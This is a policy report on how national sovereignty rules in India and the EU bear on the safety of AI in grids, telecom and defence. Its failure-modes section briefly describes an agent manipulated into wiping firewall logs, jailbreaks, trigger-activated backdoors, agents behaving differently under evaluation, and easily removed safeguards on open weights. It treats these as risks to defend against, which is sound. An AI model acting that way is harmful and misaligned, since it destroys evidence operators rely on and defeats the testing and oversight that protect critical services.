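# National sovereignty requirements and the safety of AI in critical infrastructure

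## What sovereignty requirements are and how they can affect safety

A sovereignty requirement is a rule or procurement condition that an AI system, or the cloud it runs on, must be located in the country or bloc that uses it, or have its operator, owner or builder based there. Governments have begun to apply these requirements to critical infrastructure, which includes the power, telecom, water, finance and defence networks whose failure would endanger many people or the state. Indian officials reportedly plan such conditions for telecom, power and defence, and the European Union is considering a law that would grade cloud services by their independence from foreign control.

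The goals governments cite most often for AI sovereignty are national security and economic competitiveness, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026). Many also want regulatory oversight of AI, or systems that reflect local languages and values. Making AI reliable, available and resistant to tampering is only some of what they want. A rule can therefore achieve everything its drafters intended and still make a power grid less safe, or make it safer unintentionally.

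### Degrees and layers

"Sovereign" has more than one meaning when applied to AI. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, compares two current definitions. The World Economic Forum describes AI sovereignty as relying less on foreign AI by developing domestic capabilities, while IBM describes it as the capacity of a nation or an organisation to control its own AI technology. A bank that runs a Chinese model on its own servers would be fairly sovereign by IBM's definition but hardly at all by the Forum's. Stanford HAI similarly distinguish "harder" notions, which require every component to be domestic, from "softer" ones, which require only that a government keep some control over its dependencies. They think the hard version is out of reach for most countries and that the soft one may give a false sense of security, because the vendors keep the real leverage.

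Sovereignty requirements differ in what they require to be domestic. The mildest rule requires the machines that run the system to be in the country. A rule on operation requires the people who run those machines to work in the country and answer to its courts. A rule on ownership bars operating companies that have a foreign parent. The strictest rule requires domestic developers to have built the system. Strictness usually rises in that order, but a system can meet a later condition and fail an earlier one, as when a domestic company owns a model and runs it from a data centre abroad.

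Each condition can also apply to just one part of an AI system, such as the weights, which are the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable chips without asking permission. Many developers of the strongest models keep the weights on servers they control and sell remote access, where the customer sends a question over a network and the provider's machines send back an answer. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download and run, and these models are called open-weight models.

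| | Located at home | Operated at home | Owned at home | Built at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | They stand in a domestic data centre | Domestic staff maintain them | A domestic firm holds title to them | Domestic firms design and make them |
| Cloud | Its data centres are on national soil | Staff under national law administer it | Its provider has no foreign parent | Domestic engineers wrote its software |
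| Weights | A copy sits on a domestic server | A domestic firm runs the model | A domestic firm holds the rights | A domestic developer trained the model |
| Data | Storage is domestic | Domestic staff control access | A domestic body holds the rights | Domestic sources supplied it |
| Testing | Tests take place in the country | Domestic testers run them | The laboratory has domestic owners | Domestic experts designed the tests |

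A data centre near Paris with an American owner and American-designed chips would meet a sovereignty requirement based on location, but not one based on ownership or the origin of the technology. A government may still sincerely call it sovereign computing.

### Where AI sits in a grid, a telecom network and a defence system

Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors or moves physical equipment, such as the switches in a power grid. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* gives detailed official advice on AI in such settings. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued it in December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Following the advice is voluntary.

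The agencies sort uses of AI by the Purdue model, a common way of dividing an industrial network into levels, from sensors and motors at level 0 to office systems at levels 4 and 5. Small predictive models typically run at the lower levels. Inside a local controller, they may balance loads or spot anomalies. Higher up, they check equipment for early signs of failure or recommend actions to the people in charge of a site. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, typically run at the office levels and process data that staff have exported from the plant.

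Whether a person decides before the equipment is affected matters more for safety than the level does. Some systems forecast, flag problems or recommend actions for a person to decide on, while others control the equipment directly. CISA and its partners urge caution with direct control because trouble can escalate before operators notice it, and they want operators to limit such control where no human is in the loop. They give a stronger warning about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

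In most published examples from power grids, AI advises human operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator, describes machine learning that improves forecasts and gives operators recommendations in real time. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, offers a tool that answers plain-English questions about control-room alarms (EPRI, 2026). The field is young. In 2024 NREL, a US national laboratory, described its report as the first research effort to apply language models to control-room decisions. By 2026 California's grid operator was using several AI agents daily to review planned outages. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that each night the agents process more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, and that human reviewers make the final decisions. These figures come from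 the vendor, as Khuhro is an executive at the company that built the system.

AI systems that act on whole transmission networks are further off. The case for them is that an overloaded network leaves little time to act before the disruption spreads. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes a research controller that ranks and combines switching and generation changes for that reason.

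AI in telecom networks can also either advise people or act on its own. A model might forecast traffic or sort fault reports for engineers, or it might reroute calls and power down base stations at night. In defence, one system picks out vehicles in satellite images for an analyst, while another steers a drone. An analyst who catches the first system's error loses time, but nobody is in a position to catch the drone system's error before it takes effect.

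Agents have begun to blur the division. An agent is a system in which a model, usually a language model, plans and carries out a task with software tools and little supervision. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published in May by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, says that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical work. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and organisations already seem to be using agents for riskier work than the paper advises. A follow-up in July from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) mentions logs of what agents do and a means of halting them.

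American standards work is also behind. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced in April that NIST, the US standards agency, would develop guidance on AI for infrastructure operators, covering needs such as fail-safe behaviour and rigorous testing. So far this guidance is only a concept note. NIST had also proposed adding material on AI to its main guide to securing operational technology. The September announcement of the draft, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), listed new material on railways, ships and network monitoring among the main changes, but not AI.

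### What counts as a failure

In the December 2025 guidance, "safety" means only physical safety. Examining national control requires a broader definition that covers five kinds of failure.

The most familiar kind of failure is a model making errors while in use. It may generate a plausible but false reading, or raise so many false alarms that they distract the staff. It may also drift, becoming less accurate as the plant changes and no longer resembles the training data.

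An attacker can manipulate a model by feeding it input that makes it act against its owner's interests. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent with broad permission to install software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying the record that investigators would need. Some attackers use a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards.

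Hidden behaviour is harder to find because the model performs well until some condition holds. Someone may plant it deliberately as a backdoor, which activates only when a particular trigger is present, but it can also arise without anyone planting it. The same agencies note that agents may behave differently during evaluation, so a clean test result is weaker evidence than it looks.

An operator can also lose the system suddenly if the provider goes bankrupt or ends the service, or if its government orders it to do so. The damage depends on what the operator can still do by hand. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI lose those manual skills, and want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control.

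Misuse differs from the other risks because the victim may be somebody else. A person uses a working model to do harm, for instance to plan an attack on another country's grid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates malicious use from malfunctions for this reason. A sovereignty requirement can also affect misuse. If a government pays for a capable national model and publishes the weights, the model becomes available to its own utilities and also to strangers who could use it to do harm.

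Developers address several of these failures with safeguards, which are training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from doing harm or being misused. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how developers who keep their weights closed often combine special training with automatic content filters and enforcement of their terms of use. Only the training is in the weights, so a customer who downloads a model and runs it has to supply the filters and enforcement. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), safeguards on released weights are also relatively easy to remove, and the release itself is irreversible.

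A safety evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it fails and how well its safeguards hold. For operational technology, the December 2025 guidance adds that operators should try the system first on equipment set aside for testing, then on realistic hardware outside the live network, and only then in production.

### A grid operator buys an assistant

Suppose a state-owned grid operator wants an AI assistant for its control room. The assistant would read sensor data and propose switching actions, which human dispatchers would accept or reject. Switching means opening or closing connections so that power flows around an overloaded line. It costs almost nothing, whereas the usual alternative is to pay power stations to change their output. Germany's total bill for managing congestion was €3.3 billion in 2023 and €2.9 billion in 2024.

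Those figures come from *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026), which describes a tool that does roughly half of this assistant's job. Planners at two European grid operators are evaluating the tool, which comes from the Belgian and German grid company Elia Group. It is a search program, not a language model. It changes switch settings at random, scores tens of thousands of combinations a second on a simplified model of the grid, and checks some of the promising ones with the full equations. It has 15 minutes to do this, because planners have about 45 minutes to settle the switching plan in Germany and aim for under 30 in Belgium. The tool leaves out short-circuit and dynamic stability checks, so reviewers must add them where needed. Heavy switching also moves the grid into less secure states that operators know less well.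 Reviewers therefore have substantial work to do in little time. Suppose the operator in the example wants to add a general model on top of such a tool, to read the alarms and explain each proposal.

With no sovereignty requirement, the grid operator would probably rent remote access to a frontier model, one of the most capable available, from a foreign company. Its engineers could query the model but not examine the weights, and the provider could change or withdraw the model. The provider and any outside testers it worked with would have evaluated the model in general, but the operator would still have to check whether the model's proposals suit its own grid, as it would under every rule discussed below.

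Operators can obtain by contract some of what a government hopes to gain from a sovereignty requirement. CISA and its partners advise operators to ask where a vendor hosts its models, whether the product can run on the premises without a constant internet connection, and under what conditions the operator can turn the AI features off. In the same guidance, they note that foreign companies are subject to foreign governments and may have to follow directions that go against the customer's interests, a risk that no contract can remove.

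Under a rule on location, the provider would serve the same model from a data centre inside the country. Sensor data would stay there, and a broken cable abroad would matter less, but the same company would still control the weights, could still shut the model off, and would still be subject to the same foreign law. If the rule also covers operation, a domestic firm would run the model under licence. Its staff could keep the service running through a dispute for a while, perhaps a long while, depending on whether they have a usable copy of the weights and what the licence allows.

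The operator can also satisfy a rule on location and operation in a way the industry already uses, by downloading a foreign open-weight model and running it on its own machines, if need be on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet. Khuhro reports that EPRI considers such models for cases where no outside connection is acceptable, and Choi, in *Control Room of the Future*, shows a US national laboratory's alarm tool running on an on-premises model. Nobody abroad can switch off the operator's copy, and its engineers can study the weights for as long as they like. But the operator also takes on the filtering, monitoring, updates and much of the testing that the provider would otherwise handle.

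Whether the downloaded model meets an ownership requirement depends on how the rule is worded. If the rule concerns who owns the service, the model passes, because the operator owns the machines and employs the staff. If it concerns who holds the rights to the weights, the model may fail, even though its behaviour and the operator's control over it are the same in both cases.

A rule that the model be built domestically prevents operators from simply downloading a foreign one. This is tolerable for some buyers. EDF, the French state's electricity company, is adapting models from the French developer Mistral AI to nuclear terminology and regulations, and its chairman names digital sovereignty as a reason. In Britain, National Grid presents FoSMo, a joint project of the major electricity network operators, as a domestic alternative to "fragmented or overseas solutions". An operator in a country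 without such a developer must use what local firms offer and rely on local testers to judge whether it is good enough. Alternatively, a local firm may train a foreign open-weight model further on grid data and sell it under a new name. The operator then gets much the same model, including any backdoor that survived the extra training, and whether the purchase complies depends on how the rule defines "built".

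## What India asks of telecom, power and defence

India's government is reportedly considering a condition on who built the AI models used in some critical sectors, which is the strictest kind of sovereignty requirement. The evidence is one newspaper article, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (9 November 2026), which relies on unnamed senior officials. India's existing rules for telecom, power and defence are firmer, but most were written for equipment. They cover who supplied a product and whether it contains malicious code. Only two recent documents, one a draft, deal with how an AI system behaves.

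### The November 2026 plan

According to the article, the government has already asked sectors such as defence to review how they could use models and agents from the IndiaAI Mission, its programme for funding domestic AI. Defence organisations are also developing their own air-gapped language models. Officials said the government would probably push for more use of Indian models in critical sectors that it owns and runs. One official added that it could ask critical state and central government departments to avoid foreign companies' frontier models and agents completely.

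The article names only defence and aerospace, not telecom or power. The phrase "government-owned and -run critical sectors" could cover Power Grid, the state-controlled company that runs most of India's long-distance transmission lines, and BSNL, the state telecom company. It would not naturally cover Reliance Jio or Bharti Airtel, the private companies that serve most Indian mobile customers, so even a strict order along these lines could leave them free to use foreign models. The article also leaves open whether a foreign open-weight model that an Indian company has retrained would count as Indian.

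No such order appears to have followed by early December. On 26 November the IT ministry launched another set of Indian models, Chariot-1, and its statement, as reported in IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), contained nothing about compulsory use. The public priorities of the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, are instead applications in farming, health care and education, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*.

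Two earlier episodes help explain the plan. In January 2025 the finance ministry told its departments to "strictly" avoid AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office computers because of the risk to confidential documents, according to Outlook Business' *FinMin Directs Officers Not to Use ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Other AI Models*. Members of parliament had already raised the possibility that officials were sharing secret files with foreign tools, in a question included in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Use of Applications and AI Tools for Official Purposes* (2024). In June 2026, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5, then its latest model. The Indian government responded by starting work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure, as Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra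 Development*.

The finance ministry feared leaks, and the June episode raised the fear of being cut off. Running a foreign open-weight model on a ministry's own machines would address both fears, so neither is a reason to insist that Indians build the model. Officials would need another concern to justify that, such as possible backdoors in foreign weights or the chance that foreign developers will stop publishing new versions.

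### What Indian developers can supply

The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, about $1.25 billion at the time. By November 2026 it had approved 20 models from 12 start-ups, according to Business Standard. Vaishnaw told Parliament in July that 12 of these would be large language models and 8 small ones. The minister's figures also include 9.3 million hours of subsidised chip time for 237 projects, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). An even split would give each project about 39,000 hours, which 100 chips would use up in just over 16 days, though teams training large models presumably get much more.

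The strongest candidates for technical work include Sarvam's models, the larger of which has 105 billion parameters, and EKA-1, from the Bengaluru company Soket. EKA-1 has 26 billion parameters and is designed for mathematics, coding and multi-step tasks, according to Webindia123's *MeitY unveils indigenous AI Models EKA-1, Dhr 2B and 5B* (2026). Its developers trained it on 7.5 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text a language model processes. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so EKA-1 needed at most about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eighth of the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general model poses systemic risk.

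Other models in the programme have narrower purposes. Varya generates video. The two Dhr models, from the company ZenteiQ, are small enough to run offline on a phone. Chariot-1 consists of a language model and a speech generator, and its developers worked mainly on Indian languages. They mapped 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto 350 shared letters, which cuts the number of tokens in Indian text by a factor of up to 2.5 compared with OpenAI's method, IANS reports. Fewer tokens mean faster and cheaper answers, which could help a line engineer who works in Tamil or Marathi, but they don't make the model better at judging a switching plan.

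S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, said in early November that the new models can run in air-gapped environments, a more useful property for critical infrastructure. Krishnan expects this to help businesses that have so far held back from AI. The point is fair, but foreign open-weight models can also run in such environments.

A model called "indigenous" can also depend on foreign hardware and cloud services. ZenteiQ trained the Dhr models on Google's chips in Google's cloud, so in the terms of the table above, the weights are Indian but the chips and cloud are American. Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) describes the same dependence on foreign computing and software across the country's AI industry. This matters less to an operator at first, because Google cannot withdraw a finished model that sits on an Indian server. But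 losing access to Google's chips could delay the next version and any fixes planned for it.

One official told Business Standard that some of these models had reached "up to 80 per cent of the capacity" of leading frontier models. The article gives no benchmark and does not identify the models. "Capacity" might refer to a test score, to the share of tasks on which they match the frontier models, or even to size.

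If the 80 per cent figure refers to a test score, the gap between the models is wider than it sounds. If a frontier model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, a model with 80 per cent of that score answers 76, so it makes 24 errors instead of 5. Errors compound when an agent carries out a task in several steps. If each step of a ten-step task succeeded at those rates and nobody corrected any mistakes, the frontier model would complete about 60 per cent of its tasks and the weaker one about 6 per cent. Fewer tasks would fail in real work, because people and software catch some errors, and the two models might do equally well on an easy job such as sorting fault reports. A grid operator would need to know the error rate on its own alarms and switching plans, which it can't work out from the 80 per cent figure.

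### Existing rules on origin, security and behaviour

Telecom has the most developed rules. Since June 2021, under the National Security Directive on the Telecommunication Sector, operators may connect new equipment only if the National Cyber Security Coordinator has approved both the product and its source as trusted. The operator names the product and the vendor. The vendor then discloses its owners and where the critical components come from, and officials decide with the approval of a national security committee. The equipment does not have to be Indian, and Nokia and Ericsson still supply Indian networks. Operators could keep equipment they had already installed.

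Separate rules from 2017 require vendors to have telecom equipment tested and certified before they sell it. The National Centre for Communication Security writes the security requirements, and approved laboratories in India check products for problems such as weak access controls and known vulnerabilities. These tests find flaws in ordinary software but would reveal little about an AI model inside the equipment, because a backdoor in the model's weights is not a line of code that a scanner could recognise. A model that an operator queries through a foreign cloud may fall outside both sets of rules, because officials wrote them with equipment in mind.

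The telecom regulator, TRAI, is now trying to cover AI directly. The telecom department wrote to it about a roadmap for AI in June 2019, and TRAI published recommendations four years later, according to its press notice (TRAI, 2023). EconoTimes' *India's TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026) describes draft guidelines issued on 30 October 2026, under which each operator would adopt an AI policy approved by its board. The operator would class every system as high, medium or low risk, according to its importance to the network and its possible effects on finances, operations and customers. It would validate each system and assess its impact before using or modifying it, and a designated officer would have to approve each system before its first use. Operators would also record and investigate every AI incident and report the serious ones to TRAI.

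The reported provisions do not address where a model comes from. An operator would be accountable for results whether it built the system or bought it. Comments closed on 27 November, and TRAI has set no date for a decision. It has also not yet specified how quickly operators must report incidents, according to Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*.

The draft might still favour models that operators run themselves. An operator must assess modifications in advance, so it cannot comply if it rents a model from a provider that updates without notice. It could solve this by running its own copy or by negotiating a contract that fixes the version, whether the provider is Indian or foreign.

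TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, had set out the aims in September. The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026) reports that Lahoti wants operators to prepare for automated decisions that go wrong, including by being able to override them quickly and keep services running when an AI function becomes unavailable. An Indian model could make bad decisions or become unavailable as easily as a foreign one.

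In July 2020, weeks after a deadly border clash with China, the Ministry of Power ordered laboratories in India to test all imported power-system equipment and parts for malware and other cyber threats. Imports from "prior reference" countries, or from companies under their control, also needed the government's permission. The order based scrutiny on origin, so an Indian-made controller with the same flaw as an imported one would not have faced the import test.

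The Central Electricity Authority's cybersecurity guidelines of October 2021 added duties for the companies that run the power system, such as appointing a security chief and keeping operational technology off the internet. They also let buyers choose between using trusted sources and testing for malware, once a system of trusted sources was in place. Pradhan (2026) writes in *The Making of a Mythos* that India's grids remain poorly protected despite the guidelines, mainly for lack of resources. Pradhan cites a May 2025 newspaper report that Power Grid had told officials that more than 270 substations lacked modern firewalls. A utility with such gaps has more urgent problems than which country its language model comes from.

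Defence buyers already favour Indian products. The Defence Acquisition Procedure of 2020 gave first priority to equipment that Indian firms had designed, developed and made, and that had at least 50% Indian content by cost. Measuring content by cost works poorly for AI because a foreign open-weight model is free to download, so it barely affects the calculation even if it supplies most of the product's AI capability. The requirement for Indian design might exclude such a product, depending on how officials interpret it.

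In October 2024 the armed forces also received a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI, developed by the defence ministry's research organisation. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The framework is only guidance, but of the documents India has adopted for these three sectors, it comes closest to a test of how a model behaves. It applies to Indian and foreign systems alike.

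| Rule | Status | Origin | Security | Behaviour of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted sources in telecom | In effect since June 2021 | Yes, through vendors and components | Indirectly | No |
| Telecom equipment testing | Rules date from 2017 | No | Yes | No |
| TRAI's AI guidelines | Draft, October 2026 | No | In part | Yes |
| Power equipment imports | Order of July 2020 | Yes, with extra scrutiny for some countries | Yes | No |
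| Power cybersecurity guidelines | Issued October 2021 | In part | Yes | No |
| Defence Acquisition Procedure | Issued 2020 | Yes, through design and cost | No general test | Only in trials of the whole product |
| Trustworthy AI framework for defence | Guidance, October 2024 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reported push for Indian models | Not adopted | Yes, through the developer | No | No |

If the government adopted the reported plan now, operators in the sectors it covers could face binding rules on where a model comes from before there are any on how it behaves. A department could then comply by installing an Indian model that nobody had tested for the job.

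### Buying, sharing or building

Pradhan's paper, written for the defence research institute MP-IDSA in New Delhi, considers the related problem of how India could protect its critical systems now that some AI models are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, and Indian institutions tried to get access. The paper lists four options, though it introduces them as three, and they apply fairly well to AI in infrastructure generally.

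Buying is the quickest option and, in Pradhan's view, among the worst. India would pay a great deal and become more dependent. Poorer buyers tend to get older versions with support contracts that expire, and a political dispute could end the arrangement.

Collaboration would go through Indian IT companies. TCS and Infosys already work with Microsoft and Google, which have access to Mythos through Anthropic's programme. The two Indian companies could pass defensive findings on to Indian infrastructure operators. India would keep partial control and gain some expertise, but the foreign partners would probably keep the most valuable knowledge to themselves, and their own government could still restrict what they share.

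Pradhan's third route is to replace critical foreign software with Indian software, which gives India control over its systems and the timing of updates. This is hard to do. Pradhan's example is Maya, an operating system that the Defence Ministry began developing in 2021 to replace Windows on security-sensitive government computers. Five years later, it has hardly spread beyond a few of the ministry's own systems. The ministry did not have to start from nothing, because Maya is a version of Ubuntu, a free operating system from a British company. Moving people's daily work off Windows was the slow part. An order to switch to Indian AI models could meet the same resistance in departments that have built their work around foreign ones, though few have done so yet.

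For now, Pradhan leans towards the last option, "sovereign deployment" of AI models. India would build security tools on models from Sarvam, BharatGen and the rest of the IndiaAI Mission, and use foreign open models as a stopgap where the Indian ones fall short. This is looser than the plan reported in November, which might rule out foreign models even as a stopgap.

Pradhan's evidence for this option is weak. The paper relies on two security companies, Vidoc and AISLE, that produced findings similar to Mythos's with cheaper public models, though less accurately. But the models Pradhan names are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are American, closed and much closer to the frontier than anything the IndiaAI Mission has released. The results suggest that India could manage without Mythos, but they do not show that it could rely on Sarvam instead.

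The paper is more convincing on what happens after a tool finds a flaw. In 2017 the WannaCry attack hit Indian computers through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but the computers' owners had not installed it or were running outdated software. Many critical institutions still do not know exactly what software they run. A better model, Indian or foreign, would find more flaws, but these institutions would have no more staff to fix them.

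### The argument among Indian writers

Indian supporters of domestic AI worry mostly about being cut off. In *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, Srinivasan (2026) describes sovereignty as the ability to keep working when a price, a licence or an embargo changes, and argues that no single decision in Washington, Beijing or Silicon Valley should be able to shut down an Indian hospital or court system. Srinivasan proposes a target of at least two credible sovereign models by 2030, and tested fallback systems for critical services, but does not think India needs to own everything.

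The risk of losing access to a foreign model is a good reason to have a substitute ready, but a much weaker reason for a ban. A utility could use the best foreign model available and keep an Indian one installed and tested as a backup. If the government bans the foreign model, the utility loses access to it immediately.

A similar difficulty affects the economic case. The brokerage Bernstein warned in June that reliance on foreign models could leave Indian firms with systems "one or two generations" behind those in the United States and China, according to Prokerala's *India must build foundational AI models to avoid foreign dependence* (2026). Bernstein wants India to develop its own models, and over ten years that may be right. But Indian models are behind today by the official's own figure, so requiring their use early would cause the lag Bernstein fears. Supporters could reply that developers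 improve faster with demanding customers, and that the government has to begin at some point. Industrial policy usually works this way and may well succeed here, but defence customers would be relying on these models in live systems while the models were still improving.

Some of the best-known people in India's debate over foreign AI have interests in the outcome. Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) contrasts Vivek Raghavan, who warns of "technological colonisation", with Nandan Nilekani, who wants India to lead the world in AI applications. Raghavan co-founded Sarvam, which would gain customers from the push for domestic AI, while Nilekani co-founded Infosys, which sells services in partnership with American technology companies.

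Others look for a middle course. Nitin Desai argues in Business Standard's *Four priorities for India's AI policy* (2026) that India should avoid dependence and keep "some control" over AI, rather than build all of it. Ahluwalia (2026), in *Why India's Sovereign AI Requires Global Collaborations*, argues against going it alone. Bordoloi (2025), in *GoI afraid of using foreign GenAI in absence of Indian ones*, suggests five ways the government could keep using foreign models despite distrusting them. Bordoloi's essay opens with a senior defence official who repeatedly questions a chatbot about hypersonic missiles. A foreign company that sees such questions could learn what the ministry is working on, even if no secret document leaves the building. This is a serious reason for a missile programme to keep the model on Indian machines, but a much smaller concern for BSNL if it only wants help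 sorting fault reports.

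## What the EU asks of clouds and AI in critical sectors

Unlike India's reported plan, which concerns who built a model, the European Union's main proposal concerns the cloud that runs it. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would sort cloud services into four assurance levels, or grades of independence from foreign control, and require public authorities to buy at a suitable level. A separate provision would give European bidders a modest advantage when authorities buy AI systems.

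The Act is still a proposal, according to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing last updated on 18 November. To become law, it needs the agreement of both Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Members of Parliament have begun calling for the Act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its own industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026).

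Change would be slow even after adoption. The rules would apply one year after the Act enters into force, and governments would have to complete their first risk assessments within that year. An authority that then had to change its cloud provider could take up to 12 more months. If the Act entered into force at the end of 2027, some authorities could stay with their current provider until the end of 2029.

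### The four assurance levels

The criteria in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) cover software but exclude hardware, so a service that runs entirely on American chips could still reach the top level.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Provider, equipment and data in the EU, though the customer can ask for exceptions | Subcontractors in the EU too; exceptions only for data | As level 2 | As level 3, with no exceptions for sensitive data |
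| Staff | Support from abroad allowed, with safeguards | In the EU; EU citizens if the customer requires it | EU citizens, with security clearance where appropriate | As level 3 |
| Foreign ownership | Allowed, with one condition on the home country's laws | Allowed, if the owner cannot reach data or disrupt the service | Barred, except from countries the Commission approves | Barred |
| Software | No specific audit | Full list of components; source-code audits of security-relevant foreign ones | As level 2 | Also no foreign control over design or maintenance |
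| Security certificate | None; provider shows that it meets current standards | "Substantial" | "Substantial" | "High" |
| Foreign sanctions | No rule | Foreign owner must not be able to impose them | As level 2 for approved countries | No foreign owner to impose them |
| Who checks | The provider itself | Independent auditor | Independent auditor | Independent auditor |

Level 1 mostly concerns location, so an American company can meet it through a European subsidiary with European data centres. Level 1's only condition on foreign owners is that their home country must not require providers to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021, so the condition would probably exclude Chinese-owned clouds from even the lowest level.

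Most of the detailed conditions begin at level 2. The provider must block any remote feature in foreign software that someone could use to tamper with the service, and have a plan to replace that software if the vendor fails or a foreign government restricts it. A provider with a foreign parent must also show that the parent cannot see customer data, interrupt or degrade the service, or make it apply foreign sanctions that European law does not recognise. The provider chooses and pays the auditor, who must review the result every year.

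At level 3, ownership becomes decisive. Auditors would examine every owner with 5% of the capital or votes, as well as vetoes, loans and long supply contracts that could give an outsider control. The Commission could make an exception for companies from an approved country, which would need, among other things, adequate data protection, a cloud market open to European firms, and no measures that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The United States would struggle to meet the last condition after the June directive that cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's Fable 5. Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom look like better candidates. All three have EU approval for their data protection, and the Commission discussed its plans with them before publishing the proposal.

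Level 4 removes the exception and bars foreign companies from having effective control over the design, development, maintenance or evolution of a software component. This rule comes closest to India's idea of a domestic model, but it is unclear how an auditor would apply it to a model. For example, the foreign developer of an open-weight model designed it but cannot alter a copy that a European provider has downloaded. The annex defines effective control partly as influence over technical evolution and security fixes, so a provider that can retrain and repair the model on its own might pass, while one that waits for the developer's next version might fail.

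The certificates depend on an EU cloud security scheme that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has not yet finished. Until it is ready, providers would use national schemes or, in countries without one, show that they meet the highest standards in EU law. In *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal reviewer, asked for more detail on these uncertainties. For some years, a "substantial" certificate could mean different things in different countries.

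### Does any level test how a model behaves?

The criteria set no maximum error rate for AI models, and they do not require anyone to try jailbreaks or look for backdoors. The closest criterion, which starts at level 2, forbids using data generated by the service to train AI systems that foreign companies operate. To check this, auditors can ask for a document that gives the model's name, version and training sources. They can also ask for records showing where the provider built and tested the model, which would let them confirm that the tests took place in Europe.

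The source-code audits would not fill this gap because, like India's tests of telecom equipment, they examine code, not weights. The Act takes its definition of software from an earlier EU law, which defines it as computer code, and a file of learned numbers probably doesn't qualify. The ban on remote features that could disrupt a system is slightly more promising, because an outsider might activate a backdoor by putting a trigger phrase in the model's input. Even under this reading, the annexes give auditors no guidance on how to search for a backdoor.

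The proposal does address AI behaviour in its part on research and development, where the European Commission plans to support methods for testing AI agents. The annexes also mention facilities for trying out industrial AI in realistic conditions before wide use, possibly in sectors such as energy and defence. Operators could benefit from this work but would not have to use it before buying a system. The Commission would have to review the criteria at least every 18 months and could amend them without a new law, so it could probably add a test of behaviour later.

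The levels also apply only to cloud services. An operator that runs a downloaded model on its own servers buys no cloud service, so no level applies. Remote access to a model on a provider's machines probably does count as a cloud service, although the proposal has no separate category for AI models. Cloud services include finished applications as well as raw computing power.

### Who would have to use which level

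Each government would list the public-sector activities that use cloud services and contribute to "the preservation of public order". It would look for them in critical sectors such as energy, transport and water, and in areas such as defence and policing. It would assign each listed activity level 2, 3 or 4, and the rest of the public sector would use level 1. Whether an activity is placed above level 1 therefore depends on the meaning of public order, which the proposal does not define.

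In these assessments, governments must at least consider how sensitive the data is, what would happen if a foreign state or company obtained it unlawfully, and what would happen if the service stopped. They may consider more, but they would not have to consider what would happen if the service kept running and gave bad advice.

The Commission would write the method, which has to explain when to use the highest level for the most critical activities, including defence. It could also overrule a government that chose an unsuitable level. The law firm Covington writes on its blog, Inside Global Tech, that countries could still diverge widely, and warns that authorities may put off moving to the cloud while they wait for the assessments.

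An authority could depart from its assigned level if no recognised service can do the job, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. The proposal gives no figure for "disproportionate". The law firm Eubelius notes in *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* that another recent EU proposal, the Industrial Accelerator Act, presumes that a cost difference above 25% is disproportionate. The firm expects losing bidders to bring legal challenges when authorities rely on the cost exception.

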